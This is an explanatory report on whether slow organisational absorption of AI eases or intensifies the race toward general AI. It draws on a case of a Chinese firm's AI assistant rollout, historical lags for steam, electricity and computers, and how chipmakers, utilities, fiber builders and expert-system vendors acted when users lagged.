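# Would slow absorption of narrow AI gains ease the pressure to race toward general AI?

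## What is being asked, and why might the answer go either way?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved faster than most organizations have learned to use it, so much of what existing models can do goes unused. Economies went through similar delays with steam power, electricity and computers. Meanwhile, a small number of companies are competing to build more capable models, and many of them say they are aiming for AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. The open question is whether the delay in using AI gives companies and governments more or less reason to hurry toward the next model. The answer matters for proposals to pause or slow AI development, because a slowdown is easier to agree on when the parties expect to lose little by it.

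*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes slow adoption of AI at a medical-device company in China, which it calls MedTech Corp to protect the firm's identity. In March 2025 the company opened an AI assistant to its roughly 5,000 non-production employees. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to profile the customer and draft a pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes for a manual search. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. Management then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated ones. Use jumped, but 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work, and activity surged as each month's deadline approached. In July headquarters lowered the target to 100, and branches adopted the change at different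 times. After a branch adopted it, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about nine tenths of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

So the company had a capable tool and a penalty for ignoring it. It seems to have lacked a way of working that made use of the tool, but this is an inference, because Gong and colleagues measured queries and sales, not how jobs were designed.

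How does a customer like this affect the incentives of the company selling the model? MedTech built its assistant in-house on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so the case doesn't show what any seller actually earned. But if MedTech had bought the service from outside and paid by the query, the 200-query quota would have been very good for the seller, which would have been paid even for junk queries. The cut to 100 would have reduced the seller's revenue from those branches by 30%, while MedTech's own sales went up.

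Companies can also spend heavily on AI before they see clear results. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in the first four months of the year. Uber may have got its money's worth, but the seller was paid either way. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner for personnel executives where one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what value the spending had created. A seller can do well from such customers for a time, but it then has to decide whether to help them reorganize or to build something that works without reorganization. Slow customers could plausibly push it in either direction.

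### Absorption, and what "narrow" refers to

Absorption is the process in which firms, workers and institutions change how they work to get the gains from a technology. It takes more than buying the technology or trying it out. The absorption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its users getting most of the gains.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has some reason to blame disappointing results on the customer's organization rather than the model. The finding therefore needs a little caution, but it fits the MedTech case well. AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026), a secondhand account of the study, quotes an operations director in hotel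 services on why giving each worker a faster assistant achieves so little: "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work."

Long lags are typical of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions by its users. Before the technology pays off, users must devise new processes, skills and products, which economists call co-invention. With electricity in American factories, this took two to four decades, according to research cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND. The report divides the path of any new AI capability into stages. The capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it, then reaches widely used products and workflows, and only later begins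 to have measurable effects on things like productivity, labor markets or national security. The deployment lag is the time between a developer having a model internally and releasing it, and the absorption lag comes after release. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the historical gaps will hold for AI, since software can spread almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up falls far short of absorption. Because the stages are separate, companies can be racing hard to be first with a capability while the economy has barely started to absorb the previous one.

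Narrow gains are the benefits available from using existing AI for particular tasks, such as preparing a sales visit or writing a piece of code. "Narrow" here describes the use rather than the system. "Narrow AI" often means a program that does one thing, like playing chess, but most present gains come from broad models. The DeepSeek models behind MedTech's assistant, for example, can also write essays and software. This makes it harder for companies to specialize in useful applications and leave the riskier research alone, as they could if those applications ran on specialized programs. The model that earns money from sales pitches is also a step toward more general systems, and the money can pay for the next step.

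General AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues list several, from OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" to a stricter standard that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts can depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Forecasts have moved much earlier since then, and some of the 69-year gap comes from how the survey framed its questions. Still, the respondents seem to have assumed that the world would be slow to use even a machine that could do everything.

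### The "AI summer" of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March 2023, was the first well-known expression of the hope that unused benefits might make a slowdown acceptable. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and more than 30,000 people signed its open letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Having built powerful systems, the letter said, "we can now enjoy an 'AI summer' in which we reap the rewards", while society got a chance to adapt. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)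 clarified that people could keep using systems already on the market.

This argument is about what society can do without, and the letter made no claim about what companies would want. It described the laboratories as caught in an out-of-control race, and the accompanying answers suggested that they might like a pause but feel competitive pressure to keep training. The proposed remedy was a public commitment by all of them at once. On this view, society gives up less by pausing while existing AI still has unrealized benefits, but somebody still has to get the competitors to agree to a pause.

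A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, for the same institute, that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. If the 2023 letter was right that large rewards were already available, those rewards were not enough on their own to stop the race. This result is limited, because nobody can observe how fast the same companies would have gone if their customers had been quicker to adopt AI. Aguirre also argued that there was no reason to think people needed vastly more powerful systems to get the benefits they wanted from AI, and called for investment in "narrow and controllable" systems instead. Here "narrow" describes the systems themselves, so Aguirre was asking for a different kind of product, not just better use of the existing kind.

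A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capability advances. The word comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

### Three answers

Racing pressure is what a developer or government expects to gain by advancing capability sooner, or to lose by holding back while rivals advance. No study has measured how the lag in absorbing narrow AI gains affects this pressure. There is evidence about the lag and about the race, but the arguments connecting them conflict.

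One argument is that the lag eases the pressure because developers can still earn much more from existing models. The gap between what those models can do and what people use them for is sometimes called the capability overhang. A developer could spend years helping customers like MedTech redesign their sales process without training a new model. Whether this persuades a developer depends partly on who earns the money. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies' need for transformation is "a massive creator of demand", but the influx of business he described was going to consultants.

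The opposite argument is that the lag raises the pressure to race. If customers take years to reorganize, revenue arrives slowly, and a system that could do a whole job without anyone reorganizing around it becomes more attractive to build. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which Peck quotes, names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. The quoted line doesn't propose a remedy, so it is an inference that this obstacle would speed up the race. The argument also assumes that more capability would remove the obstacle. AI Founders argues that with present models, more capability makes matters worse, because a better model produces more output for people to check.

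The remaining possibility is that the lag doesn't affect the pressure to race, because developers are racing for something that doesn't depend on ordinary customers. That could be military advantage or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. A developer can pursue recursive self-improvement with its own staff and computers, however slowly a medical-device company adopts AI.

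How developers work gives some support to this last view. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A developer may also absorb its own product far faster than its customers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees, and that the company was producing more code per person. Even there, people became the bottleneck, because non-technical employees would have needed half the work week to read everything their agents wrote. A developer in this position also still depends on its customers to some extent, because it needs outside money to pay for its computers.

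Slow adoption can lower the pressure to race, raise it or leave it unchanged, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a developer expects to earn 100 over the next few years if it builds the next model, and 60 if it holds back while rivals build theirs. The pressure to race is the difference, 40. If slow adoption leaves the present model with so many sales still to make that holding back would bring in 80, the pressure falls to 20. If customers are so slow that the present model would bring in only 30, while a new one that they could use without reorganizing would still bring in 100, the pressure rises to 70. And if the 100 and the 60 stand for research progress or military strength, which customers don't affect, the pressure stays at 40. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much a developer could earn by holding back and whether the next model would sell faster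 than the present one.

### Whose pressure?

That example has a single developer weighing a single sum. In practice, an AI company's managers, its investors and interested governments stand to gain different things, and the lag may affect each of them differently.

Managers have the widest choice. They can assign staff to help customers or to train the next model, and they can use that model in their own research before anyone else sees it. They may also want to build general AI for reasons that have little to do with this year's sales.

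Investors care more about when they will get their money back. Peck quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside the technology sector, and that companies there were pulling back. Revenue per worker and profit margins had, on average, been flat for the companies in the S&P 500 index outside seven big technology firms. AI could still have produced gains that were hidden by other costs. But an investor who agrees with Slok might refuse to fund the next, more expensive model, which would slow a developer down whatever its managers wanted. Another investor could conclude from the same figures that only general AI would earn enough to repay the spending.

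Governments, unlike AI companies, don't depend on subscription revenue. Slow absorption delays the growth and tax revenue a government might hope to get from AI, but it need not delay an intelligence agency's use of a new model, if the agency can reorganize faster than a typical company. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each country, like each company, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Its signers work for the companies, so it is better evidence about companies than about governments. A government might instead conclude that the first country to spread AI through its economy will have the advantage. Slow absorption would then be a reason to put more effort into getting existing models used, and perhaps less into reaching the next model first.

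## How long did economies take to reorganize around steam, electricity and computers?

The best-known example of a long absorption lag is the electrification of American factories. "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the Stanford economic historian Paul David, used it to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network's summary of the paper, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. The big gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after electricity went on sale. Steam took about twice as long. Computers may have been quicker, depending on the starting date used.

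### Electricity

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' writings from the period to reconstruct what happened inside factories. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

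Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Electricity let the mill use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but it didn't change the factory floor.

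Some factories then switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. By 1892, General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. Managers could shut down one shop without stopping the others, and put shops where a long shaft would not have reached. A typical factory burned 20 to 25% less coal, but this didn't save much money because fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production.

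Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. The benefits came from the layout, since machines could stand in the order in which work passed through them, and cranes could move materials through the space the shafts had occupied. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, and an average factory might have gained less, but the gain would still have been worth far more than any possible saving on coal.

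| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Usual arrangement of the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | turning the old long shafts, with some group drive |
| 1909 | 25% | group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | unit drive |

The percentages count motors, and the right-hand column is less certain. Nobody collected figures on how factories distributed their power, so Devine inferred the arrangements from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. The difference between the columns matters because by 1919 American manufacturers were more than halfway through adopting electric motors, but many of those motors were still turning shafts, and most of the productivity gain was still to come.

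In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam-era plant would have lost money by scrapping it, and adding a few motors to it brought only some of the benefits. Electricity from utilities also stayed fairly expensive until the years around the First World War. Machine tools were another obstacle, because makers had designed them for belts. Even in 1928, according to Devine, a textbook described building the motor into the tool as only a "trend".

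The gains were large when they came. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labor used to produce it, had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a shared cause. Electricity was probably not the only one. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to economize on labor just as favorable conditions for investment allowed them to build new plants. With cheaper labor or scarcer capital, the lag might well have been longer than 40 years.

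### Steam

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. The estimate combines the effects of the extra steam equipment each worker had and the falling cost of steam power.

Steam horsepower per worker from factory and mine engines grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910, and income from the engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output, which adds about 0.05 points a year over the four decades. Together, these two effects contributed 0.14 points a year. Railways added 0.07 and steamships 0.10, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.31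 points a year.

| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in British output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, so steam's strongest effect came 80 to 100 years later. These figures leave out any wider benefits, such as the larger factories and denser industrial towns that better engines may have made possible. Crafts thinks those benefits were probably also greatest after 1850. If so, including them would make the delay more pronounced.

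Steam was delayed for different reasons than electricity. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines had cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the 19th century, and later ones to 2. In a Lancashire textile mill, a steam horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 in 1870. Until engines improved, many mill owners did better with a waterwheel, and steam didn't match water as a source of power until 1830. Many early nonusers therefore had little to gain from steam yet, and were not necessarily slow to see its uses.

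### Computers

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, sorts economists' explanations for this mismatch into three kinds. The statistics might have missed the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might have been real but required a long and expensive reorganization. David had favored the last explanation since 1989, but warned that success was not guaranteed, because firms could spend years on ways of working that turned out to be dead ends.

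American productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much of the growth came from computing, including software and telecommunications equipment. By their figures, as Crafts reports them, output per hour outside farming grew by 1.54% a year in 1991–95 and by 2.43% in 1996–2001, and computing's contribution rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points. That 0.92-point rise is slightly larger than the 0.89-point rise in total growth because other sources of growth weakened a little.

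A boom in making and buying computers explains more of these numbers than a delayed payoff from reorganizing does. Of the 1.79 points, 0.77 came from greater efficiency in making computing equipment and 1.02 from firms having more of that equipment per worker. If firms had also gained from new ways of working, beyond an ordinary return on the equipment they bought, much of that gain should have appeared in the productivity of the rest of the economy. But growth from that source fell from 0.61 to 0.47 points. Other changes could have hidden a gain there, and growth accounting can't show how fast the economy would have grown without computers.

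Crafts also doubts that there was much of a paradox. Computing contributed 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90, which was half of all growth in output per hour and more than steam contributed in any period. The effect was visible when Solow wrote, but growth from other sources was so weak that few people noticed. On this reading, computers raised productivity fairly quickly, and the puzzle is why people had expected so much more.

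### How long a technology takes to arrive

These histories come from the leading economies of their day. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied a similar method to 31 technologies, including more recent digital and energy ones, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, and lags again shortened over time.

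Lags vary widely around an average like this. *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018) quotes related research in which the average lag was 42 years and the lag at the 90th percentile was ten times as long as the lag at the 10th. So neither 45 years nor 41 is a reliable forecast for a particular technology in a particular country.

These adoption lags also measure only how long a technology took to arrive, which is just one part of absorption. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from intensity of use by comparing the curves that trace a technology's spread in each country. The curves have roughly the same shape, but some start later because the technology took longer to arrive, and some run lower because the country uses it less intensively after it arrives. Research quoted in *Technologies and their diffusion* found that non-Western countries used technologies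 about half as intensively as Western ones, and that intensity of use mattered more than arrival in explaining why productivity diverged.

American factories first used electric drive in 1883, almost as soon as they could buy electricity, but took another four decades to reorganize around it. The delay before a new technology is first used could therefore shrink to almost nothing while absorption takes as long as ever.

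### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, give one reason productivity can seem to stall while firms reorganize. Co-invention, such as devising new processes and training staff to use them, is an investment, but national accounts record its cost without counting most of what it produces as output.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce goods worth 1 a year. For two years, 10 of them stop making goods and redesign everyone's jobs around new software. Annual output of goods falls from 100 to 90 while the number of workers stays the same, so statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity. But the better way of working that the 10 workers develop is worth 10 for each year they spend on it, and counting that would bring annual output back to 100.

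In the third year all 100 workers return to making goods. The new way of working, now worth 20, earns a 10% return, which adds 2 to output and brings the total to 102. Measured productivity rises 13% from its low point and ends 2% above where it started. Yet the company has only earned a normal return on an investment that statisticians never counted. Measured growth was too low at first and too high later, so a plot of measured productivity would dip and then rise past its starting point, roughly like a J. In practice a successful redesign might be worth much more than it cost, in which case part of the later rise would be a real improvement.

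Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this idea to American data on computer hardware and software, and estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. If both estimates are right, official figures understated growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Thirty years after Solow's remark, unrecorded investment in software apparently still exceeded the returns on earlier investment of this kind. They also found in the working paper that the effect of AI was small at that time but growing.

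The estimates depend on valuing investments that nobody recorded, which leaves a lot of room for error. A new technology is also hard to judge early on, because a company that is investing wisely in new ways of working and one that is wasting its employees' time will both show a dip. The flat profit margins and revenue per worker that Torsten Slok found outside the technology sector could reflect either wise investment or waste, and an investor may have to decide whether to fund the next model before anyone can tell which.

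### What the cases can predict for AI

The history of steam, electricity and computers gives good reason to expect most of AI's gains to arrive well after the tools do. It is a much weaker guide to how many years that will take, because it covers only three cases. Some economists have proposed many more general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to lasers, but David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand" and doubt that there have been so many separate revolutions.

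Steam, electricity and computers all succeeded, which is why economists study them. A technology that firms tried and then dropped has no absorption lag to measure. So these cases show that large gains can follow a slow start, but not how often they do. Someone who defends disappointing results from AI by pointing to electric motors in 1900 may be right, but the comparison alone isn't evidence of that.

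Whether lags have kept getting shorter depends on the starting date chosen for computers. The lag was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, it was perhaps 25 years counting from the first microprocessors, around 1970, but about 45 counting from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, which would mean that lags did not shorten after electricity. Any estimate for AI will also depend on the starting date, which could be the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or any of several earlier advances.

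The clearest reason to expect a shorter lag with AI is that its users have less to rebuild. Britain's investment in railways had reached 30% of yearly national output by 1855, and American manufacturers needed new buildings to get the most from electricity. MedTech, the medical-device company, could introduce its AI assistant without changing its buildings. Its difficulty seems to have been in changing how people worked. We can't tell from electrification how long that change takes by itself, because new buildings and new ways of working generally came together. AI might also help redesign the work, which electric motors could not do. In a later article, Crafts suggests that AI could make research and development more productive, and inventing new business processes is fairly similar to research.

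The reason for a lag in adoption may matter more to the race to build more capable AI than the lag's length. Steam's potential users were largely waiting for a better engine, and each improvement brought in customers for whom the old one hadn't been worth buying. If AI's users are in the same position, slow adoption gives developers a reason to hurry. Factory owners in 1900, by contrast, could already buy electric motors good enough to start reorganizing their factories. Cheaper power and redesigned machine tools helped later, but owners would still have had to reorganize even with a better motor. If AI's users are more like these factory owners, a more capable model won't shorten the wait much unless it can also take over the reorganizing.

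## Did the makers of earlier technologies slow down when users lagged?

Factories and offices took decades to reorganize around electricity and computers, and in the meantime the companies selling these technologies had to decide how much to spend on developing better ones. Those decisions are the closest historical test of whether slow absorption eases a race. Chipmakers kept improving their products because some customers could use each new chip almost at once. Electric utilities worked hard to find uses for the power they could already supply, but also kept building bigger plants. The AI boom of the 1980s and the fiber-optic boom of the 1990s ended when funding ran out. Four cases are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but none of these producers seems to have held back so that users could catch up.

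### Computer chips

Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years through the 1970s and 1980s, while American productivity growth stayed weak. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. As Clancy explains, the paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so the count measures how many people the money could have hired. Research spending also grew faster than revenue, at 14.5% a year against 12% from 1978 to 2018, according to Electronic Design's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing*. At those rates, research would have more than doubled its share of revenue.

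Chipmakers sold mostly to other manufacturers and the military, so they lost little when offices were slow to benefit from computers. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) report that in 1963 the American military bought 47% of the country's transistors by value, and computer makers about 16%. In the early 1970s, desktop calculators used nearly half the integrated circuits sold in Japan. A calculator company could use a cheaper or denser chip as soon as it had designed a product around it. An insurance office might take years to get much out of its new computer, but by then the chipmaker had been paid. An AI company that charges by the query is in a similar position with a customer like MedTech, at least until the customer cuts its quota.

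Governments also paid for research that no commercial customer was waiting for. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation* (2020) says that 40 years earlier, federal funding for chip research was more than double private funding. The association was arguing for more federal money, so it had a reason to stress this. Webre's *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (1987), a Congressional Budget Office study of a proposed research consortium, says that by 1987 most of the federal money was going to military and other noncommercial uses.

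Chipmakers suffered when computer sales lagged in the mid-1980s. By Webre's figures, world chip production fell 13% between 1984 and 1985, and American production fell 19%. Langlois and Steinmueller found that American chip companies tended to cut investment and lay off workers in slumps, because they had low profits and small cash reserves. Their Japanese competitors belonged to large electronics companies that could pay for new plants out of other income. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, found that Japanese chipmakers outspent American ones on plant and equipment by at least 15% in every year from 1982, and by about 60% in 1988.

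American companies' share of the memory chip market fell from as much as 95% for the first generation to at most 4% for the one-megabit generation of 1985, leaving out chips that IBM and AT&T made for themselves. Weak demand was one cause, but the Americans had also chosen ambitious designs that were hard to manufacture, while the Japanese scaled up a conservative one. Still, the slumps slowed particular companies and not the technology, since each new generation of memory chip held four times as much data as the one before.

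Some chipmakers also helped customers put their chips to use. According to Intel's own timeline, the company released software development tools in 1973 that made it easier for engineers to design products around its microprocessors. In 1979, when sales of its 8086 processor were lagging behind competitors' products, Intel responded with a campaign called Operation Crush, which Intel says was as big an undertaking as developing the processor. The campaign marketed the chip as a solution to customers' problems, with design aids and continuing support. Intel credits it with almost 2,500 decisions by customers to build the chip into a product, and one of those products was the IBM PC. These are Intel's accounts of its own success, and the company was reacting to competitors at least as much as to slow users. But they do show that a producer can spend heavily on helping customers while still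 competing.

The spending eventually benefited the wider economy. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes falling chip costs as a major, perhaps the main, source of the improvement in computers and communications that later raised economic performance. If chipmakers had waited for offices to catch up with the computers of 1975, some of those gains would have come later.

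### Electricity supply

Samuel Insull took over a small electric company in Chicago in 1892. Its generators had to be large enough for the busiest hours and stood idle for much of the rest. In PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*, the historian describes how Insull worked to fill that idle time. He offered ice makers a cheap rate for freezing ice at night and made similar deals with all-night restaurants. Trucks toured the neighborhoods with 10,000 electric irons, free to any household that signed up for service. Insull expected that people who had an iron and electric lights would never give them up.

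He also changed how customers paid. According to the Institute for Energy Research, which argues for free markets in energy, customers paid a flat fee for the equipment kept ready to meet their peak demand, plus a charge for the power they used.

An invented example shows why night customers were worth so much. Suppose a power station costs $1,000 a day to own and burns 1 cent of coal for each unit of electricity. If it sells 10,000 units, all in the evening, it has to charge 11 cents a unit to break even. Then an ice maker buys another 10,000 units at night for 3 cents each. The sale brings in $300 and uses $100 of coal, leaving $200 toward the cost of the station. The evening price can fall to 9 cents, which attracts more evening customers.

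Besides finding customers for the plant he had, Insull added capacity. The piston engines of the 1890s shook themselves apart if they were too large, so he asked General Electric for a steam turbine much bigger than any yet built. The company doubted that it would work and refused to take the risk. According to Platt, Insull replied, "Do it anyway. I'll take the risk." The turbine went into service at his Fisk Street station in 1903 and produced 5,000 kilowatts, according to EBSCO's *Samuel Insull*.

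Contracts with Chicago's streetcar companies paid for that station. The companies could use a great deal of electricity immediately, while many of the factories that Devine studied were still using motors to turn their old shafts. So Insull's search for customers supported better generating technology rather than replacing it, by raising the money for it and creating demand for the bigger machines' output. Customers who were expensive to reach got much less attention. Insull wired about 300 farms around his country estate to prove that rural service could pay, but Platt thinks he managed this only by manipulating the accounts. Most farms waited for the federal government's program in the 1930s.

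AI companies also have expensive equipment and similar reasons to keep it busy. But a utility with idle generators could only look for more customers, while an AI company can use idle chips to train its next model. It therefore has less reason than Insull did to go door to door looking for customers.

### Fiber-optic networks

Telecommunications companies laid $90 billion worth of fiber-optic cable between 1997 and 2001, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2002). Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that the length of fiber in American long-distance networks grew fivefold over those years, and that better transmission equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much. Together these increased potential capacity 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold. A network that was half full in 1997 would have been 0.4% full four years later if its owner had installed the new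 equipment on every fiber.

Users were not particularly slow. Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997 show why even rapid growth on the Internet had a limited effect on the whole network:

| Use | Share of bandwidth, 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
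| Total | 100% | | 399 |

The last column extends the 1997 growth rates and gives the same fourfold increase. But many investors believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three months, which would have multiplied it about 65,000 times in four years. Anyone who believed this could reasonably think that 500 times the capacity was too little. The builders got into trouble because use fell short of a forecast, which can happen even when customers double their use every year.

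The telecom bust began in 2000. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that it makes sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation, which had made the market very hard to forecast. Prices collapsed. The annual price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002, according to figures quoted by the Richmond Fed.

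How much of this was due to slow use is disputed. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported an estimate that 95% of the cable lay unused, often a few yards from the buildings it was supposed to serve, because companies had run out of money before connecting them. In those places, lack of funding caused low use as well as resulting from it. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reported a fiber maker's objection that such percentages were based on a misunderstanding of how networks operate. eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast* described a consulting firm's 2001 study that found 63% of routes between major cities at or near capacity. The fiber maker had an obvious interest in the answer, and the consultants had worked with the network companies. But *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* also concluded that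 companies had swapped and leased each other's lines too much, but had not built too many.

Whatever its cause, the crash hurt equipment suppliers much more than it affected network use. Odlyzko notes that total revenue from telecommunications services was still rising. The cable also stayed in the ground. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says networks eventually used all of it, although Communications of the ACM describes miles of it as still unused. A similar crash in AI would probably leave behind data centers and trained models, which surviving developers could buy cheaply. The race might then resume from a more advanced starting point, with fewer companies.

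### Expert systems

Expert systems were programs that applied rules engineers had written after interviewing specialists. The best-known commercial one, XCON, worked out how to configure computers for Digital Equipment Corporation's customers. The company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Investment followed, and *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives estimates of around $1 billion for 1985.

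Few buyers could repeat XCON's success. They had bought software to automate expertise and found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital Equipment itself had 59 technical employees looking after its systems. The market collapsed. According to Communications of the ACM, the main reason was that most companies couldn't build the skills they needed. This is the clearest of the four cases of failed co-invention bringing down a producer.

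But the software also had serious faults. Senator points out that expert systems were unreliable outside the situations their rules covered and could not learn. They also tended to handle only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases did little for doctors' productivity, because doctors spend little of their time on diagnosis. Relational databases came out of similar laboratories at about the same time, and companies readily adopted them. So companies could absorb new software when it was good enough, and expert systems may have failed more because of their own faults than because of their customers.

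Business use explains even less of the decline in government funding for AI. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had started a large AI program in 1983, when fear of Japanese competition was driving public spending on computing. It dropped its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987 and then turned to high-performance computing. Several of its military projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. DARPA might well have withdrawn even if insurance companies had been happy with their expert systems. Senator sees a general pattern in which commercial busts lead to cuts in research funding, but we can't tell from the timing alone which of these causes mattered here.

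The slump that followed lasted about two decades in the United States and Britain, but it did not stop AI work everywhere. In South Korea, AI funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chipmakers also kept improving the cheap general-purpose computers that had helped to displace the specialized machines used to run expert systems. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose computers later gave researchers enough power to run large neural networks, the basis of present AI.

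### Products meant to do the users' work

The makers of chips, turbines and fiber-optic cable did not expect the next version to do their customers' jobs, let alone their own research. A factory owner who bought a better turbine still had to rearrange the machines. Many AI developers do expect general AI to do work like their customers' and their own, and investors who agree may keep funding them through a period of disappointing sales that would have ruined a cable company. The three earlier cases can't show whether investors would do so.

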